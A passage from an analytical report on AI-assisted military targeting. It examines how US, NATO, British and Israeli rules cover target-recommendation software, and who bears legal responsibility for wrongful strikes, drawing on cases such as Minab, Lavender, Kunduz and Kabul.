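|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 names with locations | Armed drones that attack only those people | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
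| Anyone who scores above 90 | Armed drones that apply the rule themselves | Autonomous weapon | Yes |
| 1,000 names, but the software adds 50 overnight | Armed drones that attack everyone on the updated list | Autonomous for the 50 new names | Yes |
| 1,000 names with locations | Pilots who bomb each address | The list software is not a weapon | No |

An operator may select individual targets or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of one model. The rule about scores fails because "anyone above 90" is a general class. Yet if exactly 1,000 people score above 90, the first two versions lead to attacks on the same people after the same amount of thought, so a commander could avoid the senior review by listing those people by name instead of using the score rule.

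A stricter reading of the directive might also cover the printed list. The directive defines target selection as the identification of a target for engagement, and a commander who reads none of the files has arguably identified nobody. It also defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or weapon system, which may not describe a general signing a list at headquarters. The text does not settle either point. Neither argument would extend the directive to the fourth version, the closest to what Israeli officers described in Gaza, because the software in that version is not part of a weapon.

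The directive also aims mainly to minimise "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A missile that is aimed at a depot but veers into a school is a plain example. At Minab, by contrast, the missiles apparently hit the building that officers had chosen, because they were wrong about what it was. That strike could also be called unintended, since nobody is known to have meant to attack a school, but testing whether a weapon hits the selected target would not reveal the mistake.

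Some of the directive's standards would be useful for recommendation software. Before troops receive an autonomous weapon, officials must verify that someone is monitoring for changes in its data inputs and use that could cause it to fail. Officials doing a similar check on Maven might have asked which intelligence databases did not feed into the target list and whether users could see warnings about old entries. The check would have had to cover the old target database as well as the AI, since the wrong entry was there long before any model processed it.

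CSIS argues for treating the software chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing terms instead, because people already confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" weapons. A broad definition could cover too much. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, point out that software that only displays a shared map also influences decisions, as does every piece of information a commander sees. A definition could distinguish a map from a ranked list of people to kill. A language model that summarises reports and happens to mention one building first would be harder to classify.

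### Rules for the target itself

A defender of the current policy could argue that recommendation software needs no special directive, because US targeting rules apply to every target, whether a person or a program proposed it.

| US document | Who must follow it | Main requirement for a target |
|---|---|---|
| Joint targeting doctrine (JP 3-60) | Commanders and staff, who may depart from it in exceptional circumstances | Validate the target against the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement |
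| Target development standards (CJCSI 3370.01) | Staff who build target files | Describe and document the target to a common standard |
| Collateral damage instruction | Commands and their analysts | Identify the target positively and estimate the harm around it |
| Law of War Manual | Legal guidance for the whole department, while the law itself binds everyone | People, not weapons, must judge distinction and proportionality |
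| AI principles of 2020 | Everyone in the department who develops or uses AI | Use judgement and care, with AI that staff can trace, test and switch off |

AI-generated targets are still regulated when Directive 3000.09 does not cover the software that produced them. An officer who bombs a flour store cannot use that gap to excuse the attack. The target development standards also treat carelessly prepared target files as a serious matter. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes their warning that failures of due diligence can have "negative strategic repercussions".

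But these rules mostly govern the review of individual targets and contain little about the tool that produced them. There is no published passing standard for a program that nominates targets, although analysts must pass exams before they estimate collateral damage. If one in every ten names on the program's list is a civilian included by mistake, each officer who reviews a file may see only a plausible case, and the pattern may go unnoticed.

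The Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but has not published it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report based on internal documents. Under the earlier rules, a person starts each action. Under the new version, AI could start some steps with human supervision. A representative of the Joint Chiefs told Bloomberg that the revision had taken several years and drew on lessons from past operations. A defense official said that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously and that military leaders keep control of every engagement. The new version cannot have governed the Minab strike, which took place before the approval.

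SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a company blog post, interprets the change as moving people from starting strikes to monitoring strikes that AI has started. That goes further than the reported text, because software could start a step without starting a strike. It could open a file on a new building, for example, or flag an old one for review because its surroundings had changed. Such a flag could have helped at Minab.

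Whether a strike goes ahead when the supervisor does nothing matters more. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 10 percent of them wrong, and an officer has time to examine only 200. The officer catches 80 percent of the wrong targets among those 200 and rejects no lawful ones. If every strike needs approval, 184 go ahead and four hit wrong targets. If strikes go ahead unless the officer objects, the 800 unexamined targets are also struck, and 84 strikes hit wrong targets. The officer is "supervising" in both cases. The defense official's statement suggests that the Pentagon still requires approval, but only the text of the doctrine could confirm it.

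The AI principles cover recommendation software more clearly than the weapons directive does, because they apply to the department's AI in general. The "reliable" principle requires AI to have well-defined uses and to be tested for those uses. For example, testing how well a model finds tanks would not justify using it to decide which houses belong to fighters. The "traceable" principle requires staff to understand the technology and be able to audit its data sources. But the principles contain no numbers and no equivalent of the three-official review.

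It is less clear how the AI strategy of January 2026 fits with these documents. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) states that the strategy memo "apparently removed" the requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate judgement. The memo may have omitted the requirement without cancelling it. In June, Gallego still described the 2023 directive as the Pentagon's core policy, and Trump would have had little reason to order an update to it if it no longer applied. Still, staff who receive a new strategy stressing speed after a directive stressing judgement may reasonably conclude that their superiors care more about speed.

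Procurement rules could fill part of the gap by requiring tests before the Pentagon buys or updates the software. These rules matter more now that the military uses Maven in every combatant command. In March 2026, a Pentagon memo set out plans to give Maven the stable funding of a "program of record", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

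Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, tested the Pentagon's main process for buying software by tracing two invented projects, one for AI and one for ordinary software, through the planning documents that staff would have to write. The rules consistently supported cybersecurity and delivering software in stages, but gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing a model's behaviour, deciding when to retrain it and responding when its performance declines. Guidance on human oversight was in supplementary documents that each project office had to find and interpret for itself.

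The study examined only the planning phase of an invented project, so it cannot show whether Maven's managers missed anything. But it suggests that a project office could follow the main instruction carefully and still never write down when a model has become too inaccurate to use.

### NATO, Britain, Israel and China

NATO's targeting doctrine, AJP-3.9, guides allied operations, but members can enter reservations, as Germany did over the no-strike list. NATO's separate AI principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, according to The Cove. The alliance bought its own version of Maven in 2025 for its operational command. A shared system could make differences in members' standards for nominating targets harder to see. If one country nominates a building after checking a single source, an officer from a country that requires two may see the same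 map symbol as for any other target. The software would need to show which standard each nomination had met.

Britain's main document is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI. It covers AI across defence, so it applies more readily than Directive 3000.09 to a program that recommends targets. The Cove gives JSP 936's standard as "appropriate human oversight", while the ministry's wider policy calls for meaningful human control through involvement that suits the context.

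These phrases could lead to different practices. An officer who watches strikes on a screen and can stop them is arguably exercising oversight but may not have made any judgement about the targets. "Clear human responsibility" might require only an officer's name on each order. That officer could not tell from any of the phrases whether 20 seconds is long enough. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises Britain's latest targeting plans over human control and the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry has little evidence of whether its oversight works.

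Israel's stated policy addresses recommendation software more directly than the American directive does. It requires an analyst to identify every target and forbids relying on Lavender or Gospel alone. Applied to the list of 1,000 names, it would forbid a commander to sign until each name had been examined separately, whether drones or pilots carried out the attacks. On paper, this closes much of the gap, but the officers' accounts of cursory checks in Gaza suggest that even a good written rule may achieve little if commanders tolerate shortcuts.

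China has published positions on autonomous weapons, but outsiders know little about how its army reviews targets that software recommends. In 2018, it supported a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but defined them by criteria that Hepworth and colleagues call technologically and logically implausible. One criterion was that no human could stop the weapon once it had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, and banning it would not affect software that lists targets for an officer to approve.

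### Mission command

Under mission command, a superior sets the purpose and limits of an operation and subordinates choose how to carry it out. The approach goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army. NATO has adopted it as its general philosophy of command, and the United States, Britain and Australia also endorse it, although their practice varies.

Suppose a colonel orders a captain to stop rocket fire on a city by Friday, stay east of a river and put no more than five civilians at risk in any strike. The captain may bomb the rocket warehouse, block the road that supplies it or capture the crew. If the rockets leave the warehouse on Wednesday, the captain should remove it from the plan without waiting for new orders, because destroying an empty building would not stop the rocket fire. Australian doctrine calls the colonel's statement of purpose, method and desired result the "commander's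 intent" and says that mission command is impossible without it.

The case for delegating to software starts from the fact that commanders already delegate lethal decisions to other people within limits. Many of those limits, such as a map boundary, a deadline, a type of target or a maximum casualty forecast, are easy to express in code. An army can test a program on thousands of old files, far more than any captain will handle. Software is also not affected by fatigue or a desire for revenge.

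Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They argue that the older idea assumes machines have little autonomy and people manage every detail. They expect people to move from controlling actions to setting intent and limits as machines become more capable. But when they consider whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, their answer for several principles is "yes and no", depending on the machine's function and its role beside people.

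The Washington Times (2024) reported a similar shift at the Pentagon. Craig Martell, then its chief digital and AI officer, told a government symposium that he no longer thought a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision. He also told the newspaper that someone would always be accountable. Removing people from the loop is easier to accept in missile defence than in a planned strike on a warehouse.

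Critics of delegation argue that software cannot understand intent. A program that ranks buildings by the number of rockets recorded in their files would keep a warehouse near the top of its list after the rockets had moved, if nobody had programmed it to exclude empty buildings. A modern language model could probably draw the right conclusion if it received both the commander's order and the report that the rockets had moved. Testing could therefore partly settle whether software can act on intent. Armies could give models and officers the same past orders, change the circumstances halfway through and compare their decisions. The tests would need to cover unusual cases, since a statement of intent is most useful in situations the commander did not foresee.

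Unlike software, a subordinate can also object. Australian doctrine treats initiative as a duty, and a captain told to find twice as many fighters can answer that there are no more to find. When officers in Gaza ran short of names that Lavender had scored highly, they lowered the threshold and got more. Some human subordinates would also have supplied more names, and the officers themselves went along with the demand for them. But a person ordered to invent targets has to weigh the order against their conscience, a check that may be absent when officers can get more targets by changing a number.

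Trust in software is harder to limit to a particular task than trust in a person. Australian doctrine ties trust to competence in an assigned task, so a colonel might trust a captain to find rocket crews but not to run a hospital. People can misjudge a program's competence when it moves to a new task, because the screen looks the same whether or not the model has training data for the area where it is being used. A captain with a mistaken idea of what a fighter looks like endangers people in one area, but the same mistake in a model used by every command could affect every campaign at once. If somebody discovered the error, the military could also correct the model everywhere at once.

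The objection about accountability would remain even if the software improved. Australian doctrine includes responsibility and accountability among the elements of command, and nobody can discipline a program or put it on trial. When a colonel delegates to a captain, both can answer for what they did, and the captain's fear of punishment may prevent some mistakes. If software replaces the captain, supporters of delegation can point out that the colonel is still accountable, but nobody else is, and the colonel may know less about how the choice was made.

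The case for delegating judgement to software within limits is strongest where an army can quickly learn whether the software was right. Staff can see whether a predicted missile arrives, and they can check an image label against a better photograph. The case is much weaker for deciding that a man is a fighter, because armies seldom investigate the people they kill. If nobody looks for a program's mistakes, a commander may go on trusting it indefinitely, even if he would stop trusting a captain who was known to make the same mistakes.

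### What the rules leave open

None of these documents states how long an officer must spend on a target. Legal experts told CNN, in a report carried by KTVZ, that faster decisions raise new questions about when and how often a person needs to be involved. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described the current approach as "sprint as fast as we can with scissors". A commander could set different minimum review times for different kinds of target, since a tank in an empty desert needs less study than a block of flats. Officers might treat a five-minute minimum as the normal amount, but a requirement for "appropriate" judgement does not protect a tired officer from a superior who wants the target list quickly.

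Doctrine is just as vague about error rates. Directive 3000.09 makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it gives no figures and applies only to weapons. The Joint Chiefs' collateral damage method does use numbers, such as a 10 percent injury risk and a 90-day standard for imagery.

A limit on errors would have to account for review time. Suppose a commander will accept two wrong strikes for every 100 nominations. If reviewers catch half of the wrong nominations, the software can be wrong about four in 100. If they have to hurry and catch only a quarter, it can be wrong about fewer than three. A program that was accurate enough in a slow campaign could therefore fail the same standard in a fast one.

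The documents also do not specify who has the authority to set the score threshold for a target list. Under US doctrine, the joint force commander sets the criteria that identify targets, so that officer arguably has authority over the threshold too. In practice, an analyst or a contractor's engineer might set it, and the official who approves strikes would see only the names that passed. In the earlier example of a population of 500,000, lowering the threshold added another 9,400 civilians to the list. During the invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for a single strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians, but none of the published US rules specifies how senior someone must be to change the threshold in the software.

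## Who answers for a wrongful strike, from operator to commander

Suppose a warehouse on the target list holds only flour. An armed group kept rockets there until two years ago, but the agency that runs the target database never recorded the change. A company's software puts the building near the top of the day's list. The general in command wants 1,000 approvals a day. An analyst confirms the entry in 20 seconds, a legal adviser finds the expected harm acceptable, and a colonel approves the strike, which kills 12 workers.

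Everyone in this chain contributed to the deaths, but possibly nobody committed a war crime. The strike may still have broken the law of war, and the state may owe the families compensation. War crimes, breaches of the law of war and compensation each have their own legal test, and the test for a crime is the hardest to meet.

### The duty to check the target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, quoted in Quéguiner's review of the rules on precautions, requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians. People who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

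What is feasible depends on the situation. When Algeria joined the protocol, it declared that "feasible" refers to measures that are feasible given "the information and means available at the time", according to the text on WIPO's website. The flour store was no immediate threat, so the colonel could have waited a few hours for new video. He would have a much better excuse for not waiting if a crew had been loading rockets outside.

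It is less clear what information counts as "available" when one part of an army knows something another part does not. At Minab, an analyst's note about the school apparently never reached the target database. That could excuse the officers who approved the strike, but it is a weak excuse for the state, which could have connected the databases.

The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), an interview with the legal researcher Marta Bo, explains that planners choose which datasets their targeting software uses. Bo argues that failing to keep that data current would itself violate the duty to take precautions.

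### The reasonable commander

Courts judge commanders by what they knew or could have found out at the time, not by what emerged later. The rule is named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops burned down much of northern Norway in late 1944 and forced out its people. Rendulic told a US tribunal at Nuremberg that he had feared a Soviet advance, which never came. In 1948 the judges acquitted him of this charge, though not of others, because they considered the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time".

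The Rendulic rule has held up better than the verdict in his case. Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023) summarises a book whose contributors doubt that Rendulic thought such total destruction necessary. The plan came largely from the Nazi governor of Norway, who had political reasons for it, and the prosecutors did not press Rendulic on this. The book's editors conclude that a mistake must now be reasonable as well as honest. An attacker who misidentifies a target after failing to check the available information has not acted reasonably.

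In the extracts in ICRC's *The Hostages Trial*, the same Nuremberg judges held that a general governing occupied territory must demand further reports when the ones he receives are inadequate, and cannot use his own failure to ask as a defence. A general today could face a similar argument if his reports did not show which targets came from an algorithm, as reportedly happened in Gaza.

It is harder to say how far a reasonable commander may rely on software. Andersin (2025) argues in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* that commanders need to understand these systems better and take enough time to verify their output. A colonel who never asked what a program's accuracy figure measured would struggle to defend his reliance on the program as reasonable.

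Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, notes that the "reasonable commander" standard gives officers wide discretion. He expects AI to make the law more objective, because programmers must turn its vague terms into precise settings. This could help civilians, since an officer can hardly call it infeasible to check a target against public business listings if software can do it in seconds. But officers could also treat a high score as proof that they acted reasonably.

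### Mistake, intent and recklessness

A failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, as Bo points out, though a gross failure can be evidence of one. To prove a war crime, prosecutors must also establish the accused person's state of mind.

In the flour store case, the colonel acts with intent or knowledge if he knows the building holds only civilians and bombs it anyway. He is reckless if he sees a warning that the file is two years old, realises the rockets may well be gone, and goes ahead without checking. He is negligent if he never notices a warning that a careful officer would have seen.

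International courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case that attacking civilians recklessly is a war crime, but doing so negligently is not. The International Criminal Court (ICC) generally requires intent and knowledge, and its judges have interpreted that standard to exclude recklessness. Under Article 32 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind. Hathaway and Khan conclude that an honest mistake is a defence at the ICC even if it was unreasonable.

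The book's editors want the ICC to accept only reasonable mistakes, which would stop officers from deliberately avoiding the facts. That reform would be sensible, but Hathaway and Khan's reading fits the current text better. Hathaway and Khan also argue that the ICC's high standard applies only in that court, which was set up for the gravest cases, and that reckless killing can still be a war crime elsewhere. Other scholars treat the Rome Statute as the general standard.

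A mistake about the target is a weaker defence for people who have no legal right to fight. In 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men of murdering the 298 people aboard Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which pro-Russian separatists had shot down over Ukraine. The missile crew probably mistook the plane for a military aircraft, but killing a military crew would also have been murder. A state's soldiers normally have immunity from ordinary murder charges for lawful acts of war, so their beliefs about the target matter much more.

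### From the database to the colonel

The table follows the flour store strike up the chain. It simplifies the law, which varies between courts.

| Who | Main duty | What an accuser must prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database keeper | Keep entries current | Neglect of a known duty, or knowing help with a crime | Nobody reported the change |
| Developer | Meet the contract and disclose known faults | A breach of contract, or knowing help with a crime | The army chose the data and the settings |
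| Analyst | Verify the target | Knowledge that it was civilian or, in some courts, recklessness | Honest mistake |
| Legal adviser | Give sound advice | Knowing help with a crime | The file gave the wrong facts |
| Colonel | Verify the target and cancel if it proves civilian | Knowledge or, in some courts, recklessness | Honest mistake, or no feasible way to check |
| General | Make verification possible, and prevent and punish crimes | Personal guilt, or a subordinate's crime | No subordinate committed a crime |
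| State | Ensure that its forces obey the law | A breach by its forces | The mistake was reasonable |

The database keeper neither plans nor decides on the attack, so Article 57 may not apply to that person directly, but employment rules or military law usually do. In 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners using an outdated map took it for a Yugoslav military supply office. The CIA, which had proposed the target, later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. Such penalties for supplying bad target data are rare.

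A developer who didn't know the data was out of date has almost certainly committed no war crime. That would change if engineers knew officers were using the program to kill civilians and kept adjusting it for that purpose. Civil claims are also difficult. Under the US Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Companies therefore have good reason to put their known error rates in writing.

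The analyst could say that superiors allowed only 20 seconds for each target. The Nuremberg judges accepted orders as a defence only where a subordinate did not know the order was illegal and could not reasonably have been expected to know. An order to work quickly is not obviously criminal, so an analyst who simply had too little time would probably escape conviction. An analyst who had noticed the flour lorries outside and still confirmed the target would have a much weaker defence.

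Legal advisers have no power to order a strike. The Nuremberg tribunal acquitted Hermann Foertsch, a chief of staff who had known about unlawful killings, because he lacked command authority and prosecutors had not proved that he took part. By the same reasoning, a lawyer who assessed the flour store from a false description would not be guilty. But a lawyer might be guilty if he knew that officers were about to bomb civilians and advised them that they could skip verification.

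The colonel is the most directly responsible, and his guilt depends mainly on what he saw. If the screen gave no sign of the report's age, he was probably at most negligent. If he saw a warning and dismissed it, he may have been reckless. At Minab, senior commanders reportedly bypassed such warnings. Bo thinks it would be hard to deny that the people responsible at least consciously accepted the risk of hitting civilians. That may go too far, because a general warning about old data does not show that anyone suspected a school was there.

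### The general and the missing crime

Command responsibility lets courts punish superiors who fail to control their forces. Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, as published by Public.Law, applies when forces under a commander's effective control commit crimes because the commander failed to control them properly. It also requires that the commander knew or "should have known" that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

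The "should have known" standard is close to negligence, but it applies only to other people's crimes. In its 2016 judgment against the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, quoted by Case Matrix Network, the Yugoslavia tribunal tied a superior's liability to "a crime for which his subordinate is criminally responsible". If the analyst and the colonel honestly believed that the warehouse held rockets, the ICC would find that neither had committed a crime. A general who never asked how often the software was wrong would therefore not be liable under Article 28.

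The table shows how the general would probably fare at the ICC.

| | Colonel knew that the target was civilian | Colonel made an honest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| General also knew | Liable | Liable for using the colonel to commit the crime |
| General should have known | Liable under Article 28 | Probably not liable |

The bottom right-hand case is the gap, and a general's own rules can create it. The less time and information the general gives officers, the more likely they are to make honest mistakes. So a general who forbade all checks would be safer under Article 28 than one whose officers checked, found flour and bombed the building anyway.

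Prosecutors can also charge generals for their own acts, which narrows the gap. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers someone who commits a crime through another person, even if the other person is innocent. In the Blaškić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges held that a person can be guilty of ordering a crime if he gives an order knowing there is a "substantial likelihood" that carrying it out will involve a crime. The Nuremberg judges refused to excuse a general for crimes committed under "a policy he instituted" just because he was away from headquarters. Under Article 25 and Blaškić, prosecutors need evidence of what the general knew, so a general who carelessly failed to find out is the hardest to convict.

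Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would have to test, monitor and correct it much as they train and supervise soldiers, and could be liable if they should have known it would cause unlawful strikes. Developers and procurement officers could count as commanders too.

The proposal would cover a general who never tested the software. But Scharf and Bazzy themselves accept that software has no intent, so it cannot commit the crime that Article 28 requires. Under the Rome Statute, judges must construe crimes strictly and may not extend them by analogy, so its member states should make such a change. Calling a company's programmer a commander is also a stretch, because the programmer usually cannot give a colonel orders.

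Scharf and Bazzy's other route is to charge people as accessories. They rely on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who supplied weapons for an attack on a village. His case is a weak comparison for a strike made by honest mistake, because Katanga knew the fighters he was helping intended to commit crimes. It would fit a supplier whose customer bombed civilians on purpose.

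*New court, same division* proposes making command responsibility a separate offence, so that courts would convict commanders of their own failure rather than of their subordinates' crimes. This would describe a commander's fault more accurately, but it would close the accountability gap only if the offence also covered unlawful deaths caused by a subordinate's honest mistake.

### The state and the courts

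The state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state that breaks international law owes full reparation, which can include compensation and an acknowledgement of the wrong. The Rome Statute's rules on individual guilt do not affect the state's responsibility, according to the text on Public.Law. Human Rights Watch argues that the United States owes reparation for the Minab strike.

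Holding the state responsible seems a good way to deal with errors that no single person caused. The state chose the databases, the number of reviewers and the threshold for the target list, and it can change all of them. Hathaway argues that a state may breach its duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions through repeated, predictable mistakes, even if none of them was reckless on its own.

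A state still has a defence if its forces took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake. The lawyer Marko Milanovic, whose analysis Hathaway and Khan discuss, thinks the Belgrade embassy bombing was an honest mistake but probably not a reasonable one, because planners could have done a lot to avoid it. States often pay victims without admitting liability, and the United States paid China $28 million for the damaged embassy.

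Getting a court to order payment is much harder. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. US law bars most damages claims over the military's combat activities in wartime, so the flour workers' families might depend on a voluntary payment.

The treaties bind different groups of states. All 196 parties to the 1949 Geneva Conventions must search for people accused of the gravest violations and either try them or hand them over. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, Additional Protocol I had 175 parties in June 2025, but the United States and Iran never ratified it and Israel never signed it.

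Customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, still applies to all three states. An Israeli army speaker, giving a personal view at a roundtable documented by IIHL (2021), said custom is widely accepted to require certain precautions, although states disagree about their exact scope. Commanders of armed groups also have duties, according to *Duty of commanders* in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

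The Rome Statute had 125 member states in January 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Rome Statute*. The United States, Israel and Iran are not members, but the ICC can try their citizens for crimes committed on a member's territory. The court therefore has a basis for cases from Afghanistan and from Gaza, since the State of Palestine is a member. It has no basis for a case over the Minab strike unless Iran accepts its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council refers the case.

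In November 2024, ICC judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and former defence minister Yoav Gallant. One allegation was that they were responsible, as civilian superiors, for intentional attacks on civilians. The Rome Statute makes such responsibility harder to prove against civilian superiors than against military commanders. A civilian superior must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, according to the text in CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*.

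Most soldiers are more likely to be tried in their own country's military courts than anywhere else. Those courts can also punish lesser offences, such as negligent dereliction of duty under US military law, so a soldier who hasn't committed a war crime can still be prosecuted.

### Does software leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines which learn from experience can leave nobody to blame. People are normally responsible for a machine's actions only if they can understand and control them. If a machine keeps changing its behaviour after it leaves the factory, its maker and operator may be unable to predict what it will do.

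Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), starting from the principle that someone must be responsible for deaths in war. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmer, who may have warned that the weapon could choose wrong targets, or the commander, whose orders do not determine its choices. Nor could the machine be held responsible, because it cannot suffer punishment. He therefore concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

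The argument is weaker for software that only recommends targets, because a person chooses whether to strike. Many defenders of military AI say that the commander who adopts the tool and sets the rules for its use remains answerable. The commander does not need to predict each error to be answerable. Someone who approves a list knowing that a tenth of its entries are wrong, as the Israeli army reportedly did with Lavender, has chosen to accept that risk and can fairly be asked to justify the choice.

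Blame for a wrongful strike sometimes has little to do with the software. Scharf and Bazzy describe how Israel used an AI audio tool to find the approximate location of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, in late 2023. Officers approved a strike despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. An investigator would mainly ask whether the commanders expected clearly excessive civilian harm, and could answer that without knowing how the audio tool worked, though Scharf and Bazzy think the commanders' reliance on AI complicates accountability.

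A gap in responsibility remains for failures that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. If an image model passes careful tests but then misreads a new kind of roof as a rocket launcher, there may be nobody to blame for the first such strike, as with a hidden defect in a fuse. Once the army learns of the problem, whoever allows the model to stay in use unchanged is responsible for the next one.

The larger difficulty is that responsibility is spread over many people, as it was long before militaries had machine learning. Each person can point to someone else's mistake, but courts usually have to decide whether one person's share was criminal.

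### Kunduz, Kabul and World Central Kitchen

In October 2015, a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had been looking for a nearby building that the Taliban had seized. According to the US commander in Afghanistan, the crew sent its headquarters the hospital's coordinates a minute before firing. Staff there had access to a no-strike list that included the hospital, but did not notice the match.

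The US military disciplined 16 people, including a general. The penalties included removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining. US Central Command found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but it did not find a war crime because nobody had known the building was a hospital. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the lack of criminal charges "inexplicable" and cited precedents for prosecuting recklessness or negligence, including under US military law.

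In August 2021, a US drone crew followed a white car through Kabul driven by Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and mistook him for an Islamic State member transporting explosives. The strike killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law of war. In December 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendation not to punish anyone.

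In April 2024, an Israeli drone struck three cars from the charity World Central Kitchen one after another in Gaza, killing seven aid workers. The charity had coordinated its route with the army. The army's inquiry found that officers had wrongly believed Hamas gunmen were in the cars, and that the strikes seriously violated army procedures. Within days the army dismissed a colonel and a major and reprimanded three senior officers, including the head of Southern Command.

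| Strike | People killed | Sanctions announced | Criminal charges announced at the time |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Kunduz, 2015 | 42 | 16 people disciplined | None |
| Kabul, 2021 | 10 | None | None |
| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | 7 | Two officers dismissed, three reprimanded | None |

The sanctions correspond more closely to whether investigators found that someone had broken a specific procedure, as they did at Kunduz and in the World Central Kitchen case, than to the number of deaths. If discipline depends on such findings, loose rules can protect officers from it as well as from prosecution. Under a rule that requires only 20 seconds of review, an officer who takes 20 seconds has followed procedure. Three cases are too few to prove this link, and foreign pressure probably also influenced the Israeli response, since six of the seven dead were foreigners.

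The sanctions also fell mostly on people involved in the particular strike. The reprimand for the head of Southern Command suggests that an army can hold senior officers responsible for wider failings if it chooses to. But a reprimand is a mild penalty for someone whose decisions affect thousands of strikes. Hathaway and Khan write that, to their knowledge, no US service member has been held criminally responsible for mistakes in the country's counterterrorism strikes.

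### Punishing reckless reliance

After Kunduz, the law professor Jens David Ohlin suggested creating a new war crime of recklessly attacking civilians. He does not want courts to stretch the word "intentionally" to cover recklessness, because he thinks that could turn every lawful strike that is expected to kill bystanders into an intentional attack on civilians. Hathaway and Khan disagree, and distinguish accepted harm to bystanders from recklessness about the target. A separate crime would avoid this dispute and could carry a lower sentence than deliberate murder.

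US criminal law commonly defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Whether the risk from an unchecked target list is substantial may depend on how many strikes are counted. If a tenth of the entries are wrong, each strike has a 10 percent chance of hitting the wrong target, which a court might or might not call substantial. Over 50 strikes, the chance of hitting at least one wrong target is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 percent, assuming the errors are independent. A general who orders all 50 can therefore be nearly certain of a mistaken strike, which could kill civilians, while a colonel who approves only one of them takes a 10 percent risk.

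Courts normally examine one incident at a time, which favours the general. A new offence could instead cover the decision to adopt a target list or a review rule. The risk of mistaken strikes would have to be unjustifiable, or every general in a long war would be guilty, since even careful forces make some mistakes. The general's best defence would be that the targets were urgent and that delaying strikes to check them would have led to deaths. That defence might work for strikes on rocket launchers, but not for a strike on a flour store that could have waited until the next day.

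The main objection is that recklessness requires awareness, so commanders could protect themselves by not commissioning tests and not reading error reports. Lawmakers could make it a lesser offence to use targeting software without testing it. This would also cover a general who should have known but did not.

Hathaway doubts that more prosecutions would do much about faulty systems and puts more weight on the state's duty to correct them. She also wants the Pentagon to give clearer guidance on intent, which the 2023 edition of its 1,206-page Law of War Manual never directly addresses. These approaches are compatible, since discipline and prosecution can deter a general from banning checks, while only the state can pay for a new database.

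### What the logs would have to show

An investigator of the flour store strike would need to know what each person saw and when. People do not reliably remember one 20-second decision among hundreds, so most of the evidence would have to come from records.

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Dated history of the target entry, including objections | Whether anyone knew that the rockets had gone |
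| Software version, input data, score and threshold | Why the building was on the list |
| Copy of the screen at the time of approval | Whether the colonel saw a warning |
| Files each reviewer opened, and for how long | Whether anyone looked beyond the recommendation |
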